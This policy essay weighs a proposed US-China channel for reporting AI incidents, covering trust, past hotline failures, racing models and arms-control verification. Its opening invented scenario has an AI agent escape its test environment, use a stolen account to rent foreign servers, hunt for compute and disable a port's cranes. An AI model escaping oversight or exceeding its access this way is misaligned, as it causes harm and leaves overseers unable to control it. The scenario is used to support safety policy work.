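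The following incident is invented. An American company is training an AI agent to find flaws in software. The agent escapes from its test environment, uses a stolen account to rent servers in two other countries, and starts looking for more computing power. Three hours later it breaks into the network of a large Chinese port and damages the database that schedules the cranes, and the cranes stop. The Chinese navy, which is exercising near Taiwan that week, refuels at the same port. By the sixth hour Chinese investigators have traced the intruder to the rented servers and found that an American account paid for them. In the eighth hour the company notices that its agent is missing and calls the US government, which until then knew nothing about the incident.

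Up to this point an incident channel makes no difference. After it, events might go as follows.

| Hours since the escape | Without a channel | With a channel |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | American officials don't know which Chinese agency to call. The embassy asks the foreign ministry for a meeting. | A duty officer in Washington sends an agreed form with the time of the escape, the addresses of the rented servers and a way to recognise the agent's files. |
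| 10 | Chinese leaders receive a briefing that gives an American cyberattack as the likeliest explanation. | A duty officer in Beijing confirms receipt. Port engineers find the files and block the servers. |
| 14 | Chinese military hackers shut down the computers of an American port in reply. | Chinese leaders hear two explanations. They suspect the Americans of lying, but wait for the engineers to finish. |
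| 20 | American officials, few of whom have heard about the escaped agent, see an unprovoked attack. | The cranes are working again. Beijing publicly demands an explanation and compensation. |

Beijing has some reason to believe the form because port engineers can check it on their own machines. The form also helps them remove the agent, so a government that had really attacked the port would be wrecking its own operation by sending it. This isn't proof, because an attacker could send the same form as cover after doing the damage, which makes an early warning more credible than a late one.

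The invented incident also shows a drawback that defenders seldom discuss, which is that silence becomes suspicious once a channel exists. If the company had taken three days to notice the escape, Chinese officials could have asked why nobody in Washington had used the line, and might have taken the silence as guilt. Karson and Koh concede that neither country has good arrangements for companies to report AI incidents to their own governments. They still want work on the channel to begin now, because building it will take time and waiting for those arrangements to mature may take too long.

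### What the two governments have announced

Each government's account of the September summit covers the incident channel in a single sentence. The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes the channel in the seventh of its eight items. A planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries appears separately, after the list. This separation suggests that the AI channel will be civilian, though neither government has said who will run it.

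The two governments have not defined an incident either, as *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) pointed out about the American announcement. Washington's proposal before the summit covered only incidents that count as national security threats, and it is unclear whether the agreement kept that limit. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, set a different limit, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That objection should not apply to a channel that carries only warnings, but it might apply to a joint panel that decides which incidents are serious.

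On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. He has also said that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident, according to EconoTimes. As of 17 November, public statements still included no threshold for an alert and no procedure to follow after one.

The Shenzhen meeting doesn't seem to have filled these gaps. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination only in general terms, and Bessent's account in AsiaOne concerned military decisions.

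Any of the gaps could have made the channel useless in the invented incident. Bessent's Treasury leads the talks, but a Treasury official who receives a list of server addresses still has to find an engineer who can use it. Singer (2026) wants discussions between the two countries to draw on AI companies' technical expertise, with officials remembering that the companies have their own interests. "Swiftly" could mean an hour after an engineer notices that an agent is missing, or an hour after the company's lawyers agree that it has escaped. Choosing what evidence to share is also difficult, because a warning without technical details gives the port nothing to check, while a full record of the agent's actions might reveal more about American AI than Washington wants Beijing to know.

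### How a channel could work

Karson and Koh offer the most detailed public design for a channel. They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or compromised, and so endangers life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. A model that slowly gets worse at its job would not count. The channel would carry only technical facts, and officials would argue about blame or AI policy elsewhere. Sending a notice would be voluntary, so Karson and Koh avoid the word "reporting", which suggests a legal duty.

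Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American side of the channel with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests frontier models and deals with the companies that make them. The State Department already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges notices with Russia about nuclear forces. In Beijing, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which has the technical knowledge the ministry lacks and is close to senior leaders. The Cyberspace Administration is both a Party organ and a state body, and Karson and Koh would have it take part only as a state body.

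This arrangement would give the phone to people who can understand the message, but two of its rules could cause trouble. The high threshold would probably have excluded the Australian breach. It would also exclude an escaped agent that had not yet endangered anything, even though a warning would do the most good at that stage. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for a way to define urgent safety concerns, and these cases show why the definition matters. A lower threshold would produce more warnings, and each one would reveal something about the sender's models.

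The other difficult rule is that "clearly adversarial" incidents attributed to a state should go through other mechanisms. Although nobody expects a government to report its own cyberattack, the channel matters most when an accident looks like a state attack. In the invented incident, Chinese investigators had an American suspect by the sixth hour. Under the rule, they might have complained to another office and never asked whether the intrusion was an accident. The design therefore depends on the system's country of origin making contact first. It would be safer to let the victim, even if it suspects an attack, use the channel to ask a neutral question, such as whether the other side has lost control of a system.

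Kelly and colleagues put more weight on the habit of talking. Their institute also has a project, CATALINK, to build a resilient global communications system that could help prevent a conflict or stop one from getting worse. Such a system would be useful in a war, when an enemy might attack the cables, but most communication failures between Washington and Beijing so far have had nothing to do with equipment.

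A habit of communication also depends on people staying in their jobs. The Geneva talks of May 2024 brought together officials from the White House, the State Department and the North American department of China's foreign ministry. Months passed without a second round. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the channel did not survive the change of American administration, mainly because of how it was staffed. An American election therefore helped to close the channel, though critics usually focus on whether China will keep one open.

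### When China did not answer

The case against relying on hotlines is strong, because China has repeatedly not used them when relations were at their worst. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. Karson and Koh write that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after both events.

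In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China's foreign ministry announced eight measures in response. China cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States, including regular meetings on safety at sea, and suspended joint work on climate change, drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants. China never formally suspended the military telephone link, but Karson and Koh say the wider cancellations made it effectively unusable.

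On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The Pentagon said it had immediately asked for a secure call between the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and that China had declined. China's defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The call failed because Beijing chose not to talk, so an extra line or procedure would not have changed the outcome.

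The Belgrade bombing is arguably worse for the defenders' case than the balloon incident, because it closely resembles the situation an AI channel is supposed to fix. The United States had done harm that it called accidental and wanted to explain, but many people in China never accepted the explanation. The roles were reversed in the balloon incident, when Beijing said a civilian weather balloon had blown off course and Washington did not believe it. Both governments got their explanations across by other means, and neither convinced the other side. An AI notice has one advantage here, because engineers can test a list of files and servers in a way that nobody could test the American claim about an outdated map.

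All of these crises ended without fighting, which suggests that the two countries can manage without hotlines when they have days or weeks to calm down. The peaceful outcomes therefore give the defenders only limited support. A channel would be worth much more if an AI incident forced leaders to decide within hours, and nobody knows how often that would happen.

The military link has at least one reported success. Ruhl writes in Lawfare that American defence officials reportedly used it in 2020 to reassure China during a war scare. Chinese officers had good reason to take that call, since it offered information about something they feared. After Belgrade, Hainan and the balloon, Beijing was publicly accusing Washington of wrongdoing, and talking might have looked like backing down. Four cases can't establish a pattern, and Ruhl notes that most crisis communications are classified. But if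 this explanation is right, an American agent that damaged a Chinese port would be one of the harder cases, at least once the news became public.

### Whether technical lines hold up better

Karson and Koh would put a line in civilian agencies, restrict it to technical facts and use it regularly so that it is less likely to stop working. They think military institutions may be especially sensitive to political shocks, though they admit that no channel between the two countries is immune. They don't give an example of a civilian or regularly used line that kept working through a crisis between the United States and China.

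China's response to Pelosi's visit is evidence against the idea that civilian work is safer. Five of the eight measures suspended civilian cooperation, some of it quite technical. Civilian cooperation also did not always recover faster than military contacts. Biden and Xi agreed to resume climate talks in November 2022, about three months after the visit, but they did not agree to resume high-level military contacts or cooperation on drugs until they met again in November 2023.

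The evidence for regular use is better, although it comes from other countries. In 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Russia stopped sending the United States the notices required by New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, but said it would continue to give notice of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement. Officers in India and Pakistan routinely use a telephone line between their directors of military operations. In May 2025 the two directors used it to agree to end several days of fighting.

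Military officers run the line between India and Pakistan, while the State Department handles the American end of the launch notices, so civilian staffing can't explain why both channels stayed open. More likely, they stayed open because each side wanted the information and the people on duty already knew the procedure. A launch notice is fairly similar to an AI incident notice, because it is short and factual and keeps the other side from misinterpreting an event. But China has no similar record of exchanging routine notices with the United States and has more often cut off contact when offended, which weakens the comparison.

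The two offices would use the channel regularly only if they had something to send. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that cooperation could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. The offices could also send weekly test messages and discuss incidents that companies have already made public. If nobody in Beijing answered the test messages, Washington would find out with little harm done and could plan accordingly.

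After the September summit, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stable relations more durable. Weekly messages that continued through the next dispute over Taiwan would be much better evidence of durability.

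Karson and Koh describe their channel as one of the cheapest tools available to either government, so it may be worth having even if it is unreliable. A line that works one time in three is better than none, provided that officials keep other routes open and don't take more risks because they expect someone to answer.

### Whether China has to share the fear

The basic case for a channel doesn't depend on China sharing Western fears about AI. A Chinese official who thinks rogue superintelligence is science fiction would still want to know if an intruder in a Chinese port was an escaped American AI agent. The official would also want Washington to know if a Chinese agent had got into an American port, to avoid retaliation. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University, argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside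 competition. Xiao found it remarkable that the two governments had gone more than two years without official talks despite the growing number of incidents.

Shared fear matters more for sending warnings than for receiving them. A government that sends a warning admits to a rival that a company under its supervision has lost control of something, and it will do that voluntarily only if it thinks silence would be worse. Karson and Koh worry that Beijing might demand concessions for taking part in the channel, as it has with earlier arrangements, and they think the best protection is for both sides to feel roughly the same amount of risk. They cite China's 2025 national emergency plan, which puts AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. A government can expect such incidents without believing that AI might destroy humanity, and that expectation is probably enough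 for an incident channel.

The two sides would still have to agree on which accidents to report. Chen Yixin worries about forgeries of senior leaders, so the Ministry of State Security might treat a fake video of Xi that caused a panic as an urgent AI incident. An American duty officer who was notified of the video and asked to have it removed from an American website would probably take the request for an attempt at censorship.

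## Engagement without trust

Apart from incident notices, most of what American and Chinese officials would tell each other about AI is hard to check, so critics conclude that engagement depends on trusting Beijing. Defenders usually reply that it doesn't. Critics and defenders disagree partly because they often mean different things by "trust."

An American official can trust China in some ways and not in others. Trusting its intentions means believing that its leaders don't want to harm the United States. Trusting its statements means, for example, taking a Chinese minister's word that Chinese laboratories test new models for escape attempts. Trusting its promises means expecting it to do later what it agrees to do now. Trusting its competence means thinking that its experts understand a danger and know how to deal with it. Cold War officials in Washington had little faith in Soviet intentions,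 but they very much wanted Soviet officers to be good at guarding nuclear warheads.

Different forms of engagement need different amounts and kinds of trust. Whoever receives an incident notice has to take it seriously, at least until engineers have checked it. Experts who compare testing methods mainly need to judge each other's competence. A joint limit on AI training requires each country to rely on the other's promise, and if one secretly breaks it, the other has slowed down for nothing.

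### AI safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", which is meant to work without trust in intentions or promises. Each country keeps developing AI and also works to reduce the risks, because it thinks its own security requires this whatever the other country does. Sheehan expects the most important decisions to be made within each country and treats a binding agreement between them as a bonus.

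Talks would help engineers in both countries build safer systems. The engineers could, for example, compare ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its operators. Each government would also learn what the other is doing about safety. Sheehan thinks the Americans could learn from China too, because it has four years' experience of registering and testing models under detailed regulations.

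The talks are meant to build confidence in the other side's understanding of the technology. Sheehan writes that if Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously", the Americans can't take their word for it. But during a dialogue it often becomes obvious whether the other side has thought hard about a risk and worked on safeguards. The Americans can combine that impression with an analysis of China's interests to make a better guess about what China will do. Sheehan would walk away if Chinese officials only wanted to trade safety for chips.

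A weakness of the proposal is that self-interest may not make either country careful enough. If an American agent damages a Chinese port, most of the harm falls on people who can't vote in American elections, and Chinese leaders have equally little reason to worry about an American port. Each government weighs the harm it would suffer itself, so both could act sensibly by that standard and still leave more risk than either would accept if it had to pay for all the damage. Sheehan concedes that his approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

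R. David Edelman, a former American official, has seen something like this approach in practice. In *From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings podcast recorded at a UN conference, he described the Track II dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run for seven years. He said it takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Neither government wants terrorists to use AI to make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, and neither wants to enter a war without meaning to.

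Ryan Hass, who interviewed Edelman and takes part in the same dialogue, said that some meetings seemed to make no progress and others made a lot. Seven years of meetings show that people on both sides find the dialogue worth attending, but they are much weaker evidence that it has made anybody safer. Edelman and Hass are also not the most neutral judges, since they both take part in it.

### The 2015 pledge on cyber-theft

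The critics' best case is about hacking. For years the United States had accused Chinese state hackers of stealing trade secrets from Western companies and passing them to Chinese competitors. American officials accepted that governments spy on each other for national security but objected to spying for commercial gain. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military hackers. In April 2015 Barack Obama signed an order allowing sanctions, and by August his administration was reportedly preparing to use them against Chinese companies.

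When Xi visited Washington that September, he and Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015), in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, noted that China appeared for the first time to accept the American distinction between the two sorts of spying. They also reported observers' doubts about whether the pledge reflected the Chinese military's intentions. By mid-October Washington had sanctioned no one under the order, so it may have withheld a real penalty in return for a promise.

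At first the pledge seemed to work. A year later the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reported that network break-ins by the Chinese groups that the security company FireEye tracked had fallen from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. It warned that the hackers might simply have become harder to notice. FireEye's report, *Red Line Drawn*, shows that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. It also counts 13 suspected Chinese groups that broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between late 2015 and mid-2016.

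An article in Lawfare suggested that Xi had his own reasons to rein in the hackers, since he was centralising control of the military and fighting corruption. If so, Xi promised Obama something he was already doing.

The improvement didn't last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, according to The Washington Times (2018). A month later the Justice Department charged two men with hacking into companies that store other firms' data, allegedly in association with China's Ministry of State Security. The victims included those companies' clients in at least a dozen countries. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the alleged activity violated the 2015 commitment (*Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*).

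The failure has several possible explanations, with different implications for AI. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, considers the possibilities that China never meant to comply for long and that Xi saw the pledge as a personal commitment to Obama, which ended when Trump took office. Burke also points out that the two leaders never said where commercial spying stops and national security spying begins, so a Chinese official could steal a dual-use technology and call it national security. AI is highly dual-use, so a similar promise about AI would have the same ambiguity. Kimmel makes the related point that neither government trusts the other to judge "intent".

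The pledge is strong evidence against agreements in which China promises not to do something it could do in secret. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* adds the older example of the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. A promise not to train models above a certain size could fail in the same way unless each country had some way to check compliance.

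Information exchanges are less exposed, because the side that asks a question can see whether it gets an answer. The 2015 agreement also committed both governments to respond promptly to requests for help with malicious cyber activity. In December 2016, ministers met for the third time to review how timely and useful the responses were, according to the Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016). The meetings are little evidence of how useful the answers were. Still, a government that gets no answer finds out quickly, whereas the Americans needed years of investigation to build a public case that China had broken its promise on theft.

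An incident channel falls between the two. The United States can check a warning that China sends, but it may never know if China promises to send warnings and then keeps quiet about an escaped model. The history of the 2015 pledge is therefore a poor reason to refuse to set up a channel, though it does give the United States good reason not to treat silence as proof that nothing has gone wrong.

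Many critics accept this distinction. The R Street Institute supports continuous dialogue and crisis channels and opposes only formal limits. McGuire, who led policy on Chinese AI at the National Security Council under Biden, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing probably wouldn't honour a safety agreement and that nobody could verify one, but still accepts a dialogue confined to AI safety. The remaining dispute is whether such a dialogue would teach the Americans anything.

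### When costless statements carry information

A Chinese delegation can easily say that China tests its models carefully. The Americans learn something from this statement only if a country with poor tests would be less likely to make it.

Suppose the Americans think Chinese laboratories are equally likely to be good or bad at testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. If a Chinese delegation would claim the testing is good in either case, the Americans should still put the chance of good testing at 50% after hearing the claim. But suppose a delegation whose laboratories test badly would admit it 60% of the time, because it wants help with a danger it also fears. A claim of good testing would then raise the Americans' estimate to about 71%, and an admission would show that the testing is bad. The Americans learn more in the second case because the Chinese side gains something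 by telling the truth.

The example depends on an overlap of interests, since both countries would benefit if the Americans helped China stop terrorists from misusing its models. On other questions their interests don't overlap. Each government would like its rival to believe it is willing to slow down, even if it isn't, because the rival might then relax. A careful government and a reckless one would therefore say the same thing, and the listener should ignore both. Where interests overlap only in part, a delegation may be able to say credibly that a danger worries it, but not exactly how much.

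This suggests starting with misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups, which Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese university centre on international security, also considers the most promising area. Kimmel reached a similar result by polling seven former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety. They rated 12 possible topics for usefulness and for the chance of progress. Topics concerning non-state groups and biological or chemical weapons did well on the two scores combined. The poll was tiny, and Kimmel recruited mostly from personal contacts. The former officials were less hopeful than the people from the unofficial talks about nearly every topic, and gave only two better than even odds of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software.

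An admission that embarrasses the speaker can be informative even when interests conflict. Edelman said that Chinese participants had told him the technology was moving faster than their government could keep up with. A government that likes to appear in control gains little from that remark, so the remark is more believable than another assurance that China takes safety seriously.

Sheehan's argument depends on competence being harder to fake than good intentions. Anyone can claim to care about a risk, but someone who has never tested a model for dangerous abilities will struggle to answer detailed questions about such testing, so conversation can reveal some of what they know.

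Chinese delegates could prepare for such questioning, though. Beijing could choose them from the small group of Chinese scientists who have studied loss of control for years. They could read the published Western research, rehearse answers to the likely questions and describe a testing programme that had mostly not been carried out. If a question became too detailed, they could say the answer was secret. American experts would often have to say the same, so a refusal wouldn't reveal much. The delegates could also hide what they knew by pretending to be confused about a method so that the Americans would explain it.

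Questions about failures are harder to prepare for. An engineer who has run a test many times can usually say when it gave a false result and what the team changed afterwards, and a colleague can ask follow-up questions that no briefing paper covers. The Americans can also check some claims without asking. Many of China's best models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so American researchers can test their safeguards directly.

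Even perfect questioning would reveal only what the people in the room understand. The scientists might be sincere and expert but have little influence over the ministries that want faster growth. Sheehan accepts that understanding a risk doesn't guarantee action. That possibility is probably a bigger problem for his argument than deliberate deception, because the Americans could judge the delegation correctly and still be wrong about what China will do.

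The Geneva talks of May 2024 are hard to interpret. According to McGuire, the United States sent leading technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. McGuire takes this as proof that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get technology. Hass blames poor preparation and says the two sides arrived expecting different agendas. The Americans presumably already knew that export controls mattered a great deal to Beijing, and they learned little about Chinese testing because the people who did it weren't there.

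Chinese officials can also draw conclusions from who takes part. The R Street Institute objected that Bessent's Treasury should not be setting technical standards for AI safety. Suspicious officials in Beijing could infer from Treasury's involvement that Washington's real interest was trade.

### Whether visibility calms a race

Sheehan also argues that information reduces the pressure to race. If leaders know nothing about the other country's tests and guardrails, they will assume it has given up on safety to win, and may feel they have to do the same. Two formal models examine the related question of how a race changes when competitors know more about each other's capabilities.

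*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

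A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and when *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins.

A team that cuts safety is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. With two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two sets of parameter values.

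| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (*e* = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity (*e* = 0.5, μ = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The model's best-known result is that total ignorance is always safest. This has little to do with diplomacy, because Washington and Beijing already have a fair idea of what their own laboratories can do. Talks could at most teach each government the other's capability as well, which makes a disaster more likely in the first row and less likely in the second.

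The danger comes from close races. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.9, the leader can be 90% safe and still win. If the lead is 0.1, the leader can be only 10% safe, because taking more precautions would make it worthwhile for its rival to cut corners and overtake it.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this set-up but add luck. Two states compete, and the one with the higher score doesn't always win. If a state leads by *d*, its chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)), where *m* is called decisiveness. When *m* is 0, each state has an even chance of winning. When *m* is very large, even the smallest lead guarantees victory, and the results match those of the older model.

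If one of two equally capable states cuts its safety level by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 52% when *m* is 1, to 65% when *m* is 6, and to more than 99% when *m* is 50. When *m* is low, a state would be foolish to risk a disaster for such a small advantage, even if it knew its rival was right behind it. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore find that sharing information about capabilities usually lowers the risk. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the extra danger when they learn they are close. Keeping capabilities private is safer only in highly decisive races.

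In the example they plot, with enmity at 0.9, the change comes when *m* is about 6, which is not a very extreme race. A general who heard that skipping a tenth of the safety work would raise the chance of victory from 50% to 65% might well be tempted to skip it.

Their historical examples also give mixed support. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the case to show how secrecy can feed a race, but the Americans had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so learning the truth evidently didn't persuade them to stop. The space race shows that revealing progress can also feed a race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed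 how far the Soviet programme had come, and the United States hurried to catch up, launching its own satellite less than four months later.

For AI, the answer depends on how decisive a lead would be, which nobody knows. Before the Beijing summit, McGuire put China about eight months behind. That lead might become permanent if the leading country can use its AI to speed up its own research, but it might not matter much if laboratories quickly copy each other's methods and several companies can prosper at once. Officials who talk about a race for supremacy are treating *m* as high, and in these models that belief is enough to make them cut corners.

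Neither model directly tests Sheehan's claim. In both, states learn about each other's capabilities, while Sheehan mainly wants states to learn about each other's safety practices. A state that sees its rival being careful should be less afraid of losing to it, but if the state is slightly behind, it also learns that a small cut in safety might be enough to get ahead. Which effect is stronger probably depends, again, on how much a small lead is worth.

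In one version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, carelessness by the losing state can also cause a disaster, as it surely could with AI. The overall risk goes up because neither state gets the full benefit of its own precautions. That is a reason to doubt that national self-interest would make two countries careful enough if they acted separately.

Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, compared the two models and called the effect of disclosure on racing unclear, partly because real AI developers may not simply maximise expected value. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own. Defenders of engagement can reasonably say that visibility might reduce racing, but not that it generally will. Their case is weakest when the two countries are level and both think a small lead would decide everything.

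### When the aim is a binding limit

*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reported that the September 2026 summit produced no binding limits on AI. Some people in the AI safety community eventually want such limits. Kimmel describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China declare how much computing power they have and pause AI training by 2029. An agreement like that would need either trust in promises, which the 2015 pledge did nothing to strengthen, or verification good enough to replace that trust.

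Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that verification can in principle replace trust. A state that can detect cheating immediately and respond doesn't need the other state to be honest. But an inspector who sees enough to catch cheating may also see things that would help in a war, a problem Coe and Vaynman call a trade-off between transparency and security.

In their model, one state is tempted to arm in secret and another tries to watch it. The first state keeps its word only if its expected loss from being caught is at least as large as its expected gain from cheating. If it would gain 20 by cheating and lose 50 by being caught, the watching state needs at least a 40% chance of catching it. Satellites and spies might provide a 15% chance, and inspectors might raise this to 60%. But if the inspectors would also learn where the first state's defences are weak, that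 state might prefer an arms race to letting them in. When no level of inspection is both revealing enough for one state and safe enough for the other, no deal is possible, even if a deal would leave both better off.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several periods. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made other governments suspect that Iraq still had forbidden weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wanted them to keep watch on Germany. The most successful agreements of that period limited large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.

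The R Street Institute cites the same naval agreements in its case against signing anything. Japan left the treaty system in 1934 and began building without limits, and the other members were left with navies planned around rules that Japan no longer followed. Spies had solved the problem of secret cheating, but they couldn't stop a member from leaving openly. A limit on AI training would also need to address open withdrawal, for example by giving each country the right to resume training as soon as the other does.

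The R Street Institute says that AI has nothing comparable to the tonnage of a battleship, which is slightly too strong, since advanced chips are physical objects and large data centres use enough electricity to be hard to hide. But counting chips doesn't show what they are used for. The same data centre could be used to train a forbidden model, answer customers' questions or do military work, and an inspector who looked closely enough to tell which might see the model itself. Researchers are looking for ways to confirm compliance without exposing anything else, which is one reason verification often appears on lists of topics for joint work.

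McGuire thinks the United States should instead start by tightening export controls until its lead is much larger. China would then be more likely to keep an agreement, he argues, because superior American AI would make it fear detection and punishment. This seems to conflict with his statement that any agreement would be impossible to verify, unless he means only agreements made while China is close behind. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, he hopes American intelligence could become good enough to make inspections unnecessary. China would have no comparable way to check on the United States, so it would have to rely on an American promise.

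## Whether helping a rival make AI safer also makes it stronger

The United States could help China make AI safer without relying on any Chinese promise. If Chinese engineers get better at keeping an AI agent inside its test environment, fewer agents will escape and break into American computers, regardless of what the engineers think of the United States.

Critics reply that safety help could also make Chinese AI stronger. Other countries benefit if Chinese AI is less prone to accidents, but they might feel differently about help that also made a rival's AI more capable. Defenders often cite a Cold War case in which safety help did not make the rival stronger.

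### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents a thief or rogue officer from arming it without a code controlled by senior commanders. The United States developed the locks for weapons it was sharing with its own allies. Around 1960 it was spreading nuclear weapons among NATO forces in Europe, and records collected by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that officials feared an ally might seize a weapon or a psychotic person might try to fire one. President Kennedy paused the deliveries until planning for the locks was under way. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could make weapons both safer and readier for use. Kennedy went ahead, and the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon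 in NATO commands, including those meant for American forces.

An unauthorised Soviet launch would also have killed Americans, so the administration let Moscow know about the idea. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's top lawyer, described the locks in a speech at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The United States shared no hardware. The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks, though it is hard to say how much they owed to the American description. The Americans risked little, because a lock doesn't increase a warhead's range, accuracy or explosive power.

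The United States did not repeat the gesture with China in the 1990s or Pakistan in the 2000s, although it had reason to fear an accident in both countries. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding tried to explain the difference in "Keep your enemies safer" (European Journal of International Relations, 2024). Part of his answer is that the early locks were so simple that an engineer who heard the principle could build one without learning how an American warhead worked. Later locks sat deep inside the weapon. Useful advice about them involved practical know-how that engineers usually pass on by working together, and it could easily have revealed something about warhead design.

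The other part of the answer is earlier contact between experts. American and Soviet scientists had been meeting since 1957 at the Pugwash conferences, a series of unofficial talks on nuclear weapons. People who know each other's work can better judge what is safe to say and whether to believe what they hear. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws the same lesson and argues that a lack of earlier engagement hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour it.

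The Chinese case fits this explanation only loosely. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that the two countries began to cooperate on nuclear science, power and civil safety soon after the political opening of the early 1970s. He adds that China was eager to learn. So there was plenty of contact, but little of it concerned weapons. The weapons laboratories started regular exchanges only in the mid-1990s, and these ended after a U.S. House committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs.

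With Pakistan there were other obstacles. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its weapons but had decided that legal restrictions ruled out providing the locks. Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a hidden "kill switch". More contact between experts might have eased that suspicion, but it wouldn't have changed the law. The cases are too few and too different to show how much the earlier contact mattered.

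Contact can also lapse. In 2016 the United States and China jointly opened a centre outside Beijing for nuclear security training. According to NTI (2026), an American nuclear-risk organisation, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject, though experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026. If Ding is right that complex safety technology can be shared only between people who already know each other, those meetings matter more than their modest agenda suggests, and the same would be true of meetings on AI.

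### Why AI is less like a lock

Many AI safety techniques have a capability externality, meaning that they also make the model more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters tend to prefer a model that refuses to help build a bomb, but they also prefer one whose code runs, so the same ratings improve both its safety and its capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) write in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that users prefer smarter models. RAND adds that the method will teach a model Chinese Communist Party ideology as readily as American values.

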